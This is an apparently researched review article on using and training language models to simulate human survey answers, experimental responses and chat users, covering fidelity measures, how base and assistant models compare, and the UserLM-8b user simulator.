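# Training language models to simulate human behaviour

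## What it means for a language model to simulate a person

A language model is a computer program that takes the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark). It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Most people know language models as assistants that answer questions or write code, but since about 2022 researchers have also used them to produce the replies that people would give to a survey question, an offer in an economic game or the last message in a conversation. A model in this role is a simulator. Social scientists use simulators to try out questionnaires and experiments before they pay human participants. AI developers use them to play the human side of conversations with a system they want to test or train.

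### From predicting text to predicting a person

Developers build a language model in stages. The first stage yields a base model: they run a very large corpus of text through the program, and at each position the training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. People wrote most of that corpus, so a good guess about the next token is usually a good guess about what some person wrote next. Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, a dissertation from the University of California, Berkeley, describes the outcome as a mixture of voices. A stretch of text rarely settles who is writing it. The best prediction is then an average over the people who might be, weighted by how likely each of them is:

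$$p(y \mid x) = \int p(y \mid x, z)\, p(z \mid x)\, dz$$

Here *x* is the text so far, *y* is the continuation, and *z* is the speaker's hidden state (identity, beliefs, wants and intentions). Kang claims only that trained models behave as if they tracked *z*, not that the network evaluates this integral.

Post-training is any further training of a base model for a purpose. Usually the purpose is to make the model helpful, and the result is called an assistant model. Based on Kang's evidence, assistant models match human text less closely than the base models they came from.

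Changing a language model's context changes its predictions without any retraining. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gives the example that "home" is a more likely next word than "bananas" after "Can you come", but a less likely one after "Can you eat". A persona prompt does the same thing on a larger scale by adding a description of a person to the context. Argyle and colleagues took respondents from the American National Election Studies, a long-running US survey, and turned each one's record into a first-person backstory with details such as ideology, party, race, gender and age. They then measured the probabilities that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, gave to different completions of the sentence "In 2016, I voted for...".

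So the object of interest is a conditional distribution. Write *y* for the reply, *x* for the conversation or question, and *u* for whatever the researcher knows about the speaker. A simulator is an estimate of

$$p(y \mid x, u)$$

and for a reply of several tokens this is the product of the probabilities of each token given everything before it. Any language model supplies such a number for any reply. Whether the numbers agree with what people do is an empirical matter, and it depends a good deal on *u*. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, leave *u* out and predict the next turn from the earlier turns alone. In the user models of Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, it is a short statement of what the user wants from the conversation. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase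 Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, go to the other extreme: their *u* can be the transcript of a two-hour interview, about 6,500 words on average.

### Three tasks and three targets

Researchers use this distribution to predict the single most likely reply, to produce a set of replies in the right proportions, or to generate text that reads like a person's own writing. A model's success at one of these tasks is weak evidence that it will succeed at another.

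Suppose that 60% of the voters in a town would say yes to a new tax. Without further information, the most likely answer for each voter is yes, so a hundred simulated voters who all give their most likely answer vote unanimously and badly misrepresent the town. Sampling from the distribution instead gives about 60 yeses and 40 noes, but it predicts individual voters less accurately. A sampled answer matches the voter's own 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while always guessing yes is right 60% of the time. In this case, ranking simulators by how often they match individual answers therefore favours the unanimous one.

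Argyle and colleagues used GPT-3's probabilities to estimate both overall vote shares and individual votes. Averaged over respondents, the probability of a vote for Mitt Romney in 2012 was 0.391, against 0.404 in the survey. For Donald Trump it was 0.432 against 0.477 in 2016, and 0.472 against 0.412 in 2020. When they instead rounded each probability to a definite vote, it matched the respondent's own vote in 85 to 89% of cases. Agreement depended heavily on partisanship. It was 97% for strong partisans and, in 2020, a near-chance 53% for pure independents.

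The most common failure in current practice is getting the proportions of answers wrong. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, asked GPT-4 whether a shop may raise the price of snow shovels after a storm, using one-line personas ranging from "You are a socialist" to "You are a libertarian". In about half of the combinations of persona and price, all 100 runs gave the same answer. Real socialists and libertarians are surely less unanimous, although the original human survey can't confirm this directly because it did not record politics. Part of the problem may be how researchers extract the distribution from the model. Miller (2025), in *Social Science Moves In Silico*, reports work by Nicole Meister at Stanford in which the probabilities a model assigned to the answer options matched human proportions poorly. The same kind of model came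 closer when asked to describe the likely distribution in words or to write out the answers of 30 people.

Simulating a person's manner of speaking is another distinct task. Argyle and colleagues had GPT-3 list four words that describe Democrats or Republicans, as survey respondents had done, and showed both sets of lists to 2,873 people. These judges took 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of the GPT-3 lists to be human, a difference well within chance. But they were worse at telling the writer's party from a GPT-3 list (52.8% correct) than from a human one (60.1%), so the GPT-3 lists carried less information about the writer.

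The target of a simulation can be people in general, a group, or one individual. In the notation above, these differ only in *u*, which is empty for people in general, a description that many people share for a group, and one person's own record for an individual. Group-level fidelity is how closely simulated answers match the distribution of answers in a population. Individual-level fidelity is how well the simulator predicts which person gives which answer. Group-level fidelity does not imply individual-level fidelity. If a perfect set of simulated answers were shuffled among the respondents, the percentage giving each answer would stay the same, but the answers would no longer reliably match the individuals.

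A persona prompt that seems to describe one person often works only as a description of a group. Park and colleagues asked 1,052 US adults the core questions of the General Social Survey and then had Claude Opus 5.5 predict each person's answers. Always choosing the sample's most common answer, which requires no information about the individual, was right 59.3% of the time. Prompting the model with the person's age, race and party raised accuracy only to 60.4%, while using their interview and survey answers together raised it to 72.8%. Labels can help much more in predicting group averages. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a study of the European Social Survey in which adding the respondent's country to the prompt raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52.

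### Log-likelihood and perplexity

A score for simulators should distinguish the right proportions from the wrong ones, and log-likelihood can. It is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the person actually said, so it is zero for a reply predicted with certainty and falls without limit as the reply becomes less probable under the model. Researchers usually average it and flip the sign to get a loss, which is measured in nats if they use the natural logarithm.

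Return to the town. A model that predicts 60% yes and 40% no has an average loss of

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.4 \ln 0.4) = 0.673$$

and one that predicts 95% and 5% has

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.95 + 0.4 \ln 0.05) = 1.229.$$

Both put yes first, so a count of correct guesses cannot separate them.

| Predicted yes / no | Correct if it always guesses the likelier answer | Average loss (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
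| 60 / 40 | 60% | 0.673 | 1.96 |
| 50 / 50 | 50% (a tie) | 0.693 | 2.00 |
| 95 / 5 | 60% | 1.229 | 3.42 |

The overconfident model has a higher loss than a model that gives both answers equal probability. Nearly all of the overconfident model's loss comes from the 40% of voters who said no, each of whom adds about 3 nats.

Perplexity is the same quantity on a different scale. For a text of *N* tokens, Naous and colleagues compute it as

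$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

that is, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 2 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it faced two equally likely tokens. Lower is better, with the caveat that two models which cut text into tokens differently do not have directly comparable figures.

The 60/40 model matches the town exactly but still has a loss of 0.673 nats. This loss comes from the voters' disagreement with one another, and no change to the predicted proportions can remove it. The 95/5 model has an additional loss of 0.556 nats, which a model can eliminate only by predicting the true proportions. As Kang points out, ordinary next-token training minimises exactly this excess, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is why the training suits simulation so well in principle.

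On a multiple-choice question, a model also gives some probability to replies that are not on the list. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2022) rewords the prompt until the total probability of the permitted options is close to one, then divides each option's probability by that total. Some commercial models do not provide access to their probabilities, so researchers have to draw many samples, or ask the model to state a probability and score the stated value.

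### A person who would answer differently on another day

Even one individual can have a distribution of answers, because she may answer the same question differently when asked again. Park and colleagues' participants repeated 79.5% of their General Social Survey answers after two weeks. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.612 between the first and second answers of 2,058 people, about four weeks apart, after subtracting the average answer to each question. So for an individual, *p(y | x, u)* is best read as her propensity to give each answer, and a single answer is one draw from that distribution.

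The same 60/40 result can come from two different towns. In the first, 60% of people always say yes and the rest always say no, so a predictor that knows each person well enough could reach zero loss. In the second, everyone decides afresh each morning, with a 60% chance of yes, and no interview, however long, will bring the loss below 0.673. A single survey can't distinguish the towns, but asking everyone on two different days can, because repeat answers agree 100% of the time in the first and 52% in the second. Real populations evidently lie somewhere in between.

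Instability in people's answers therefore limits how well any predictor can do, and the limit depends on how predictions are scored. If someone says yes on nine days out of ten, the lowest possible average log loss on her answers is 0.325 nats, and always guessing yes is right 90% of the time. Her own answers on two different days agree only 82% of the time (0.81 + 0.01), so a good predictor can match her answers more often than she does herself. The 79.5% is therefore a benchmark, as Park and colleagues call it, and not a strict maximum. For correlations, if 0.612 is the share of variation that is stable, even a perfect predictor of the stable part would correlate with one day's answers at √0.612, or about 0.78.

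Accuracy "as a percentage of the human level" can also be misleading, because always giving the most common answer already scores 75% on that measure. Park and colleagues reached 72.8% accuracy, which is 92% of the human level of 79.5%. But the interviews and surveys closed only about two thirds of the gap between the most-common-answer score and the human level.

A faithful simulator should also reproduce how much people's answers change when they are asked again. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, show that simulated Americans' opinions follow party lines too closely. The common remedies (more random sampling, instructions to be diverse, longer backstories) weaken this pattern largely by making each simulated person's answers erratic. On Qwen, an open model, the remedies left consistency between two askings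 at 33 to 59% of the level that people showed over ten days. High consistency doesn't prove fidelity either, because a model can give the same wrong answers each time. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which put the same 30 simulated respondents through the same questions 20 times, 23 of 31 models were at least as repeatable as the human reference figure.

### A table of past remarks

The other awkward case for the definition is a table of every remark a man has made, together with what prompted it. On those occasions the table is a perfect simulator, because it gives probability 1 to what he said and so has zero loss. Nobody would want to call it a simulation of him, though, because it has no row for a new question. If it gives every unrecorded reply a probability of zero, its loss becomes infinite the first time he says something new.

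A bigger table does not help, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ possible strings of 20 words, and almost every conversation of any length is new. The table fails because it cannot predict what the person would do in new situations, not because of how it works inside. The definition and any test of it therefore have to apply to situations outside the record.

A language model may reproduce an experiment's results because it has seen them before, since its training text contains many published surveys and experiments. Aher and colleagues therefore require that neither the procedure nor the training data include earlier results of the experiment, but concede that this rule is hard to enforce on a model someone else trained. As a fallback, they invented variations, including a new scenario based on Stanley Milgram's obedience study, in which participants believed they were giving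 electric shocks. Horton and colleagues translated the snow-shovel question into ten languages and had GPT-4 write ten versions with other goods and occasions (bread before a holiday, for instance) and ten meant to upset the result. The effects persisted, which counts against word-for-word recall, though a model could produce the same effects by having learned a general rule that libertarians tolerate price rises. Stronger evidence comes from experiments published after a model was trained. Miller reports that Luke Hewitt and colleagues found GPT-4 as accurate on such experiments as on older ones.

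For individuals, the same precaution means testing the model on withheld questions. Park and colleagues kept the target answers out of the model's input and dropped questions that overlapped in substance with the interview. A simulator that passes such a test has generalised from the record in some way. Gandhi and colleagues hold that this requires implicit reasoning about the speaker's intent and beliefs, but a low loss is not enough to establish that a model reasons this way.

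### Where the idea came from

Simulated users are older than large language models. Engineers who built spoken dialogue systems for tasks such as finding a restaurant needed far more practice conversations than they could record. An early simulator chose the user's next act from the system's last act alone, which made its users incoherent, according to *A Sequence-to-Sequence Model for User Simulation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2016). In 2007 Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*, gave the user a goal and a stack of things still to say. For a user who wants a central bar that serves beer, the stack has those requirements on top, then requests for the name, address and phone number, and a goodbye at the bottom. If the system offers a wine bar, a correction goes on top of the stack and comes out first. The framework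 is probabilistic, according to *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023), although later writers often call it rule-based and the 2007 version's probabilities were set by hand. It already estimated the user's next act from the dialogue and the user's goal. To test the simulator, Schatzmann and colleagues trained a system on simulated dialogues and then tried that system on 40 people, who got a correct recommendation in 145 of 160 conversations. They did not measure how closely the simulated users resembled real ones.

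Large language models made the hand-built goals and stacks unnecessary, because a description in plain English could now serve as *u*. Several groups realised this at about the same time. *Social Simulacra* (2022) filled planned online communities with thousands of invented members, including troublemakers, so that designers could see what might go wrong. Argyle and colleagues built "silicon samples" of voters, taking the mix of backstories from a representative survey because people who write on the internet are not representative. Horton and colleagues, whose first draft also used GPT-3, proposed giving the model preferences and putting it into situations, as economists do with their idealised rational agent. *Generative Agents* (2023) added a memory and a procedure for reflecting on it, and had the resulting characters live together in a small game world. Aher and colleagues reran four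 classic studies with simulated participants who differed only in title and surname. Three produced much the same results as they had with people. In the fourth, which asked for estimates of obscure quantities, most participants simulated with the newer models gave exactly the right answer, even for the melting point of aluminium. Aher and colleagues suspected that this was caused by the post-training that makes assistants truthful.

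## Why assistants make poor simulated people, and how a user model is trained

Aher and colleagues blamed post-training when their simulated participants knew the melting point of aluminium. Researchers can test this kind of suspicion by comparing an assistant model with its base model, since developers of open models often publish both. The two models share an architecture and a training corpus, so any difference in how well they predict people comes either from post-training or from how the researcher questions them. Differences in questioning account for a good part of the disagreement between the studies below.

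### Assistants against their own base models

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with Psych-201, a collection of records from hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. Each record is a plain-text transcript of one person's whole session, with the instructions, everything the participant was shown and every response in order. In the sample transcript, the participant has to press E if a compound word exists in English and R if it does not. The participant correctly presses R for "bunkpunk" and E for "bloodshed", but mistakenly presses R for "seaplane". A good simulator has to assign some probability to mistakes like this.

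Binz and colleagues scored each model by the average negative log-likelihood of responses from participants set aside for testing. For every experiment, they expressed the difference between a base model and its post-trained version as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. In three families of open models (Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3), the average loss of fit across experiments was 0.11 for instruction tuning (which teaches a model to follow requests), 0.14 for training in step-by-step reasoning and 0.07 for training that adds image processing. The base model fit the responses better in almost every direct comparison.

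These effects are small, since by the usual convention even a *d* of 0.2 counts as small. If the scores were normally distributed, a *d* of 0.14 would mean that a random score from the reasoning model is worse than a random score from its base model about 54% of the time. The result is convincing because it recurs so regularly across model families, sizes and kinds of post-training. An awkward prompt doesn't explain it either. Binz and colleagues left out the chat formatting that assistants normally receive, because the assistants did even worse with it.

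The gap has also grown with each generation of instruction-tuned Qwen models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Binz and colleagues take this as a sign that newer post-training methods push models further from human behaviour. That is plausible, but the base models improved over the same period, so the gap would have widened even if the assistants had not changed. The figures therefore don't show that newer assistants predict people worse than older ones, and they come from a single model family.

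The fit worsened in every type of experiment, most of all in reasoning and in psycholinguistics (tasks about words and their meanings). Binz and colleagues suggest that people reason with shortcuts, which a base model learns from human text and then loses when it is trained to give correct answers. For psycholinguistics, they point out that a base model is mainly a model of human language, so further training for another purpose is likely to make it less accurate on these tasks. They did not test either explanation. Post-training can also improve the fit, as they found with Centaur, a Llama model trained further on records of experiments, so the problem seems to be what developers currently train assistants to do.

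### More than overconfidence

One explanation is that assistants are overconfident. Log-likelihood penalizes overconfidence severely, as with the model that predicted a 95/5 vote in a 60/40 town, and post-training is known to make a model's output less varied. If overconfidence were the only problem, an assistant would still rank the same answer first as its base model and would only exaggerate its probability. It would then guess people's choices correctly at least as often as the base model does.

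Binz and colleagues checked this on the experiments with a fixed set of options, by counting how often a model's most probable answer was the one the person gave. The post-trained models were also less accurate on this measure. So post-training sometimes changes which answer is most probable, and greater determinism cannot be the only cause of the lost log-likelihood. But the test doesn't show how much each effect contributes, and greater determinism could still account for most of the loss.

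There is a simple way for both to happen at once. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training, people rate replies and a reward model learns to predict their ratings. The developer then trains the language model to earn a high reward without moving too far from its starting point. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, cite the known solution to this problem:

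$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here π₀ is the model before this training, *r* is the reward for a reply, and β sets how strongly the training penalises the model for departing from π₀.

Suppose π₀ correctly predicts that the town will vote 60% yes and 40% no on the new tax. Raters like to hear yes, so yes earns one more unit of reward than no, and β is 0.5. Training multiplies the odds of yes by *e*², or about 7.4, which raises the prediction to 92% yes. The model is now badly overconfident, but its top answer is still yes, which is right for 60% of voters. If raters prefer to hear no, the same arithmetic lowers the prediction from 60% yes to 17%. The model's top answer becomes no, which is right for only 40% of voters. This kind of training can therefore exaggerate a majority or reverse it, depending on whether people do what raters approve of.

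### A benchmark on which assistants do better

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, arrive at results that seem to contradict all this. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets, including opinion polls, moral dilemmas, gambles, personality questionnaires and ratings of jokes, with participants from more than 130 countries. A model has to predict how a group's answers divide among the options. The score is

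$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{TVD}(P,U)}\right)$$

where *P* is the human distribution, *Q* the model's prediction and *U* an even split among the options. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, so predicting 95/5 for the 60/40 town gives a distance of 0.35. A perfect prediction scores 100 and one no better than an even split scores 0. (When people really do split evenly, the denominator is zero, so in practice Hu and colleagues divide by its average over the dataset.)

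The best of 45 models was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an assistant that Anthropic released in February 2025, with 40.80. The best base model reached only 15.90, and ten models did worse than an even split. The open models that come in both versions allow a more direct comparison:

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 13.34 | 27.61 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.21 | 16.56 |
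| OLMo-2-32B | 15.90 | 18.32 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 13.83 | 9.59 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.56 | −21.36 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.84 | −12.04 |

The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. Instruction tuning raises the large models' scores here and sharply lowers those of the small ones. The first row is puzzling because the base version of Qwen2.5-72B had the best fit of any model that Binz and colleagues tested on Psych-201, yet the instruction-tuned version scores twice as high as the base version on SimBench.

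Hu and colleagues also tested whether models that simulate people better score higher on other benchmarks. Across eight models with scores published elsewhere, the SimBench score had a correlation of 0.939 with MMLU-Pro, which has difficult multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. The correlation was 0.862 with GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, and only 0.479 with competition mathematics. They conclude that simulating people draws on broad, knowledge-intensive reasoning.

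This does not conflict with the Psych-201 result, because all eight models are assistants. The correlation indicates which assistants simulate groups better, not how the same models would have scored without post-training. With only eight models, a standard 95% interval for the MMLU-Pro correlation runs from about 0.69 to 0.99, and the interval for competition mathematics from about −0.34 to 0.89, so there is only weak evidence that the two correlations differ. Three of the eight are different sizes of Llama 3.1, and larger models tend to do better at nearly everything. Size alone could therefore produce much of the same pattern, although broad knowledge may well be what matters.

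Reasoning before answering did not reliably improve scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.80 to 39.46 when it was allowed to think first, and GPT-4.1's fell from 34.55 to 33.11 when it was told to reason step by step, though OpenAI's o4-mini gained about one point from a higher reasoning setting. Hu and colleagues suspect that deliberation makes the predictions too rational for people who mostly answer on instinct.

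The averages also hide large differences between topics. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67.2 on American opinion questions, but below zero on joke ratings, on a questionnaire about Machiavellian attitudes, and on the Moral Machine, a collection of dilemmas about whom a driverless car should spare. The low score on the Machiavellian questionnaire is what one would expect from training on approval, since raters rarely reward a model for endorsing manipulation, which some respondents do endorse, but the low score on joke ratings is harder to explain this way.

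### How both results can hold

Much of the conflict is explained by how Hu and colleagues obtained the predictions. They read the probabilities of the answer options directly from base models, but asked instruction-tuned models to write down what percentage of the group would choose each option. When they read the probabilities directly from instruction-tuned models as well, the scores fell sharply for every model they tried, often to far below zero. The base models then scored higher, as Binz and colleagues also found by scoring probabilities directly.

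Forecasting a group's answers is a different task from answering as one of its members. A pollster can forecast a town's vote without voting like the town, and an assistant can state percentages that it does not reproduce when it answers as a member of the group. Meister's experiments on describing a distribution in words also suggested this. It makes sense that a test of academic knowledge would predict success at forecasting, since a forecast of what Slovak women think about income inequality depends on knowledge of Slovakia. For a multiple-choice survey, a researcher can draw simulated answers from the forecast. That isn't possible in a conversation, which has no list of options to attach percentages to.

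Psych-201 also tests whether a model can predict one person's next response from that person's earlier ones. SimBench tests predictions of group distributions, which contain none of this individual detail, so a model can do well on it without being able to predict a particular participant's responses. SimBench's total variation distance also penalizes overconfidence less than Psych-201's log-likelihood, because the distance can never exceed 1 and the log-likelihood penalty has no upper limit.

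The models' age may also matter. Those on SimBench date from 2024 and early 2025, and the Qwen assistants are from the Qwen2.5 generation, for which Binz and colleagues measured a loss of only 0.04. They found the larger losses in Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, which Hu and colleagues did not test.

Even on SimBench, instruction tuning doesn't help on every question. Hu and colleagues sorted the questions by how much people disagreed, measured by the entropy of their answers from 0 (everyone agrees) to 1 (an even split). Across 13 pairs of models, instruction tuning improved scores by up to 40 points where people nearly agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8, and became a loss above that. For a yes/no question, an entropy of 0.8 is roughly a 76/24 split. The 60/40 town has an entropy of 0.97, so the base model would tend to do better there.

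Two imaginary models illustrate the pattern. A confident one always predicts 95/5 for the right majority, and a cautious one always predicts 70/30. In a town that votes 90/10, the confident model's distance from the truth is 0.05 and the cautious model's is 0.20. In a town that votes 60/40, the distances are 0.35 and 0.10. Neither model has learned anything about either town beyond which side is ahead, yet each looks like the better simulator in one of them. A benchmark with many near-unanimous questions will favour the confident model.

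The correlation between disagreement and the benefit of instruction tuning is −0.942, but this is for averages over bins of questions, and individual questions scatter much more widely. In a separate regression, disagreement, the dataset and the model together explained only 17% of the variation in how far predictions were from the truth.

Hu and colleagues also tried to break down the effect of instruction tuning. They attribute a loss of 1.74 points to the reduced variety of the model's predictions and a gain of 6.46 points to everything else, for a net gain of 4.72. They suggest that the gain comes from following instructions better. But only the instruction-tuned models were allowed to state percentages, and the statistical model cannot separate this advantage from the effect of the training. Given how badly the same models did when they could not state percentages, I expect that advantage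 to account for a large share of the 6.46 points.

Single questions may also be a different kind of task from long sessions. SimBench contains only self-contained questions, while the average Psych-201 participant gave about 125 responses, many of them reactions to earlier events. Shapira and colleagues compared base models with assistants in both situations. They used 120 pairs of models and 10,050 decisions by people who were bargaining, negotiating a price, buying from a seller who might lie, or playing repeated games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. For each pair, they checked which model's probabilities correlated better with people's choices. Base models did better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons, and they kept a clear lead when both models received identical prompts. Telling the models to play selfishly did not eliminate that lead.

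The assistants predicted people's choices better than the base models did in 57 of 71 pairs on games that people played only once, and in 62 of 90 on choices between two lotteries. Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training teaches a model how people ought to behave, which is a good guide to simple, isolated choices but a poor one once people retaliate, bluff or hold a grudge. In support, they calculated each one-off game's Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own). People's choices correlated with it at 0.62, the assistants' predictions at 0.41 and the base models' at 0.28.

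Shapira and colleagues compared predictions with single decisions in the repeated games, but with the share of people who chose each option in the one-off games and lotteries. The assistants' success in the one-off games and lotteries could therefore reflect an advantage at predicting group averages, as on SimBench, and have little to do with history. The opening rounds of the repeated games help separate these explanations, because there is no history yet but the target is still a single decision. Assistants won those rounds by 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion, then lost heavily from the second round on. History therefore probably matters, but only the bargaining margin is much larger than chance would produce, so the evidence is weaker than it appears from the headline counts.

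### Reversing the roles

Assistants probably make poor simulated users, because a conversation with an AI system has a history, offers no fixed options and varies a great deal from person to person. Developers still usually simulate users by telling an assistant to play one. Naous and colleagues instead trained a model, UserLM-8b, to simulate users.

Naous and colleagues started with the 478,498 English conversations in WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT. Many were near-copies of one another (a single prompt template appeared in 81,196 of them), and removing these left 384,336. They divided the conversations by user, identifying each user by country and scrambled internet address, and put about 90% of users into the training set and the rest into validation and test sets. If they had divided the conversations at random, the same person could have appeared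 in both the training and test sets, and the model could have scored well by recognising that person's habits.

Next, they had GPT-4o write a one-sentence summary of what the user wanted in each conversation. For someone who typed "List to me 5 beautiful sights in Algeria", for example, GPT-4o wrote that the user wants recommendations of places to see in Algeria. The level of detail is a compromise, because a researcher cannot steer the simulated user towards a task without a stated intent, but a model given a complete intent merely repeats it.

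The summary is written with hindsight. In another of the paper's examples, a user asks whether an allergy drug causes weight gain and only later asks how much weight one can lose by giving up sugar. The summary mentions both, so the model's input includes from the start an interest that the user may have developed during the conversation.

UserLM is trained by ordinary next-token prediction, but it learns to produce the user's turns instead of the assistant's. A conversation with three user turns yields four training examples. The model learns to write the first message from the intent alone, and the second and third from the intent and the conversation so far. After the assistant's last reply, it learns to produce a special marker that ends the conversation. The marker is necessary because real users generally leave without saying so, and a model trained only on their messages would never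 learn when to stop. In total, this gave 1,047,930 training examples.

Naous and colleagues trained a user model from the base version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and also tried starting from the assistant version. Training on over a million examples of user behaviour did not fully undo the assistant version's earlier post-training. On PRISM, a separate collection of 8,011 conversations, the model that started from the base version had a perplexity of 7.42, against 27.25 for the other. It also wrote less like an assistant and was better at ending conversations, although it was slightly worse at sticking to its role and intent.

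A base model still needs extra training to be a useful simulated user. Before that training, Llama 3's base version had a perplexity of 40.86 on PRISM, worse than the 36.29 of its assistant version. The likely reason for this apparent conflict with Psych-201 is that the base model had never learned the chat format, whereas the Psych-201 transcripts were plain text.

### How UserLM compares with GPT-4o and with people

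With a perplexity of 7.42 against 36.29, UserLM-8b gave each token of the real users' messages nearly five times the probability that Llama 3's assistant version did, on a geometric average. Both models divide text into tokens in the same way, so the comparison is fair. Without the stated intent, and so without its hindsight, UserLM's perplexity was 14.92 and the assistant's 40.25, which is still a large difference. Naous and colleagues report no perplexity for GPT-4o, but they compared its behaviour with UserLM's on six other measures:

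| Measure (%) | GPT-4o playing a user | UserLM-8b | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in opening messages | 74.42 | 94.55 | 94.01 |
| Words copied from the stated intent (lower is better) | 7.68 | 2.69 | 1.68 |
| Ending the conversation when the user did (F1) | 1.38 | 63.54 | – |
| Naturalness, by an AI-text detector | 3.31 | 80.21 | 90.15 |
| Keeping the user's role | 38.85 | 93.95 | – |
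| Keeping to the original intent | 70.95 | 94.65 | – |

GPT-4o had instructions to make occasional typos, type lazily and spread its request over several messages, but the detector still classified its messages as machine-written almost every time. GPT-4o also hardly ever ended a conversation. The F1 score in the table combines how often the model was right when it ended a conversation with how many of the real endings it identified. Assistants score badly because they nearly always continue the conversation.

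Detectors learn mainly from the output of assistants, as Naous and colleagues point out, so a high naturalness score shows only that UserLM doesn't write like an assistant. The perplexity is better evidence that it writes like a person.

To test whether a simulator keeps the user's role, Naous and colleagues had the simulated user ask a multiple-choice question. The assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. In most cases, GPT-4o dropped the user's role and answered. To test whether the simulator keeps to the user's intent, the assistant offered to change the subject. For example, when the user asked who sang a certain song, the assistant offered to talk about unusual musical instruments. GPT-4o accepted the change of subject in nearly three in ten conversations.

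Neither test has a score from real users for comparison. Their score would presumably be below 100, because some would guess at the answer to their own question and some would happily hear about unusual instruments. USP-8b, another group's user model, scored even higher than UserLM on both tests (98.05 and 97.55), but that does not make it more realistic. The tests do show that GPT-4o often slips back into acting as an assistant.

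Naous and colleagues claim that better assistants make worse simulators. GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini at ending conversations, staying in its role and keeping to its intent, but better on the other three measures. These mixed results support the more modest claim that a stronger assistant is not automatically a better simulated user.

### A lower score for GPT-4o

Naous and colleagues used the simulators to test GPT-4o as an assistant. The simulated users brought it 65 problems, which were either mathematical word problems or small programming tasks, and had ten conversations about each. GPT-4o solved 74.6% of the problems when it also played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues regard the lower figure as the more realistic estimate of how GPT-4o would do with real people.

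No real users attempted these problems, so it is unclear which figure is more accurate. UserLM's wording is closer to that of real users, which is a reason to take its result seriously. But a simulated user can also make an assistant fail in ways a real user would not, for instance by leaving out a fact the problem depends on.

The results for the two kinds of problem suggest that this happened. GPT-4o's success rate as the assistant fell from 85% to 46% in mathematics, but only from 70% to 63% in programming. The overall averages imply that about three tenths of the problems were mathematical, so mathematics accounts for roughly 70% of the overall fall. Solving the mathematical problems required every fact in them. GPT-4o as the user revealed 97.1% of these facts, and UserLM revealed 76.5%. No assistant can reliably solve a problem with a missing number. Real users forget things too, but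 someone who wants an answer to a word problem may well copy out all of it.

In 43.8% of conversations, UserLM also made demands that were not in the original problem, compared with 1.1% for GPT-4o. In programming tasks, these were mostly examples of the desired output, names for functions, or restrictions such as not using Python's built-in `min` and `max` functions. Real programmers ask for such things, though nobody measured how often they would on these tasks. In a mathematical problem, an invented condition could change the correct answer.

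The UserLM in this experiment also differed somewhat from the one in the earlier tests. Its unfiltered messages were not good enough, so Naous and colleagues prevented it from starting a message with "I", "You" or "Here", and discarded messages that repeated earlier ones. They also discarded messages longer than 25 words, because long messages tended to give away the whole problem at once, and did not allow the model to end the conversation. The word limit forces the simulated user to reveal information in pieces, which is one of the behaviours they present as realistic. The doubts about missing facts apply less to the programming result, because UserLM and GPT-4o revealed similar shares of the information as simulated users (76.6% and 79.1%), and GPT-4o's success as the assistant differed by 7 percentage points between them.

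## What to reward when training a simulator

Next-token prediction, the method behind UserLM, rewards a model for the probability it gives to what the user typed. In theory a simulator needs no other target, but real models fall short of the true distribution of replies. Log-likelihood also doesn't distinguish between the parts of a message, so a gain of one nat on a user's spelling counts as much as the same gain on whether she agrees.

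In 2026 several groups tried other rewards, and they disagreed about LLM judges. Two found that training on a judge's scores made a simulator less like a person, while two others found that it produced their best simulator. All four used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several candidates for the same conversation, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes those that score above average more likely.

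### Likelihood with hidden reasoning

Gandhi and colleagues asked whether a model predicts people better if it first writes out its reasoning. They took DailyDialog, a collection of short written conversations about everyday life, and split each training conversation before every turn except the first. This gave 76,052 examples, each with a context *x* and the real next turn *y*. Their model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small assistant model.

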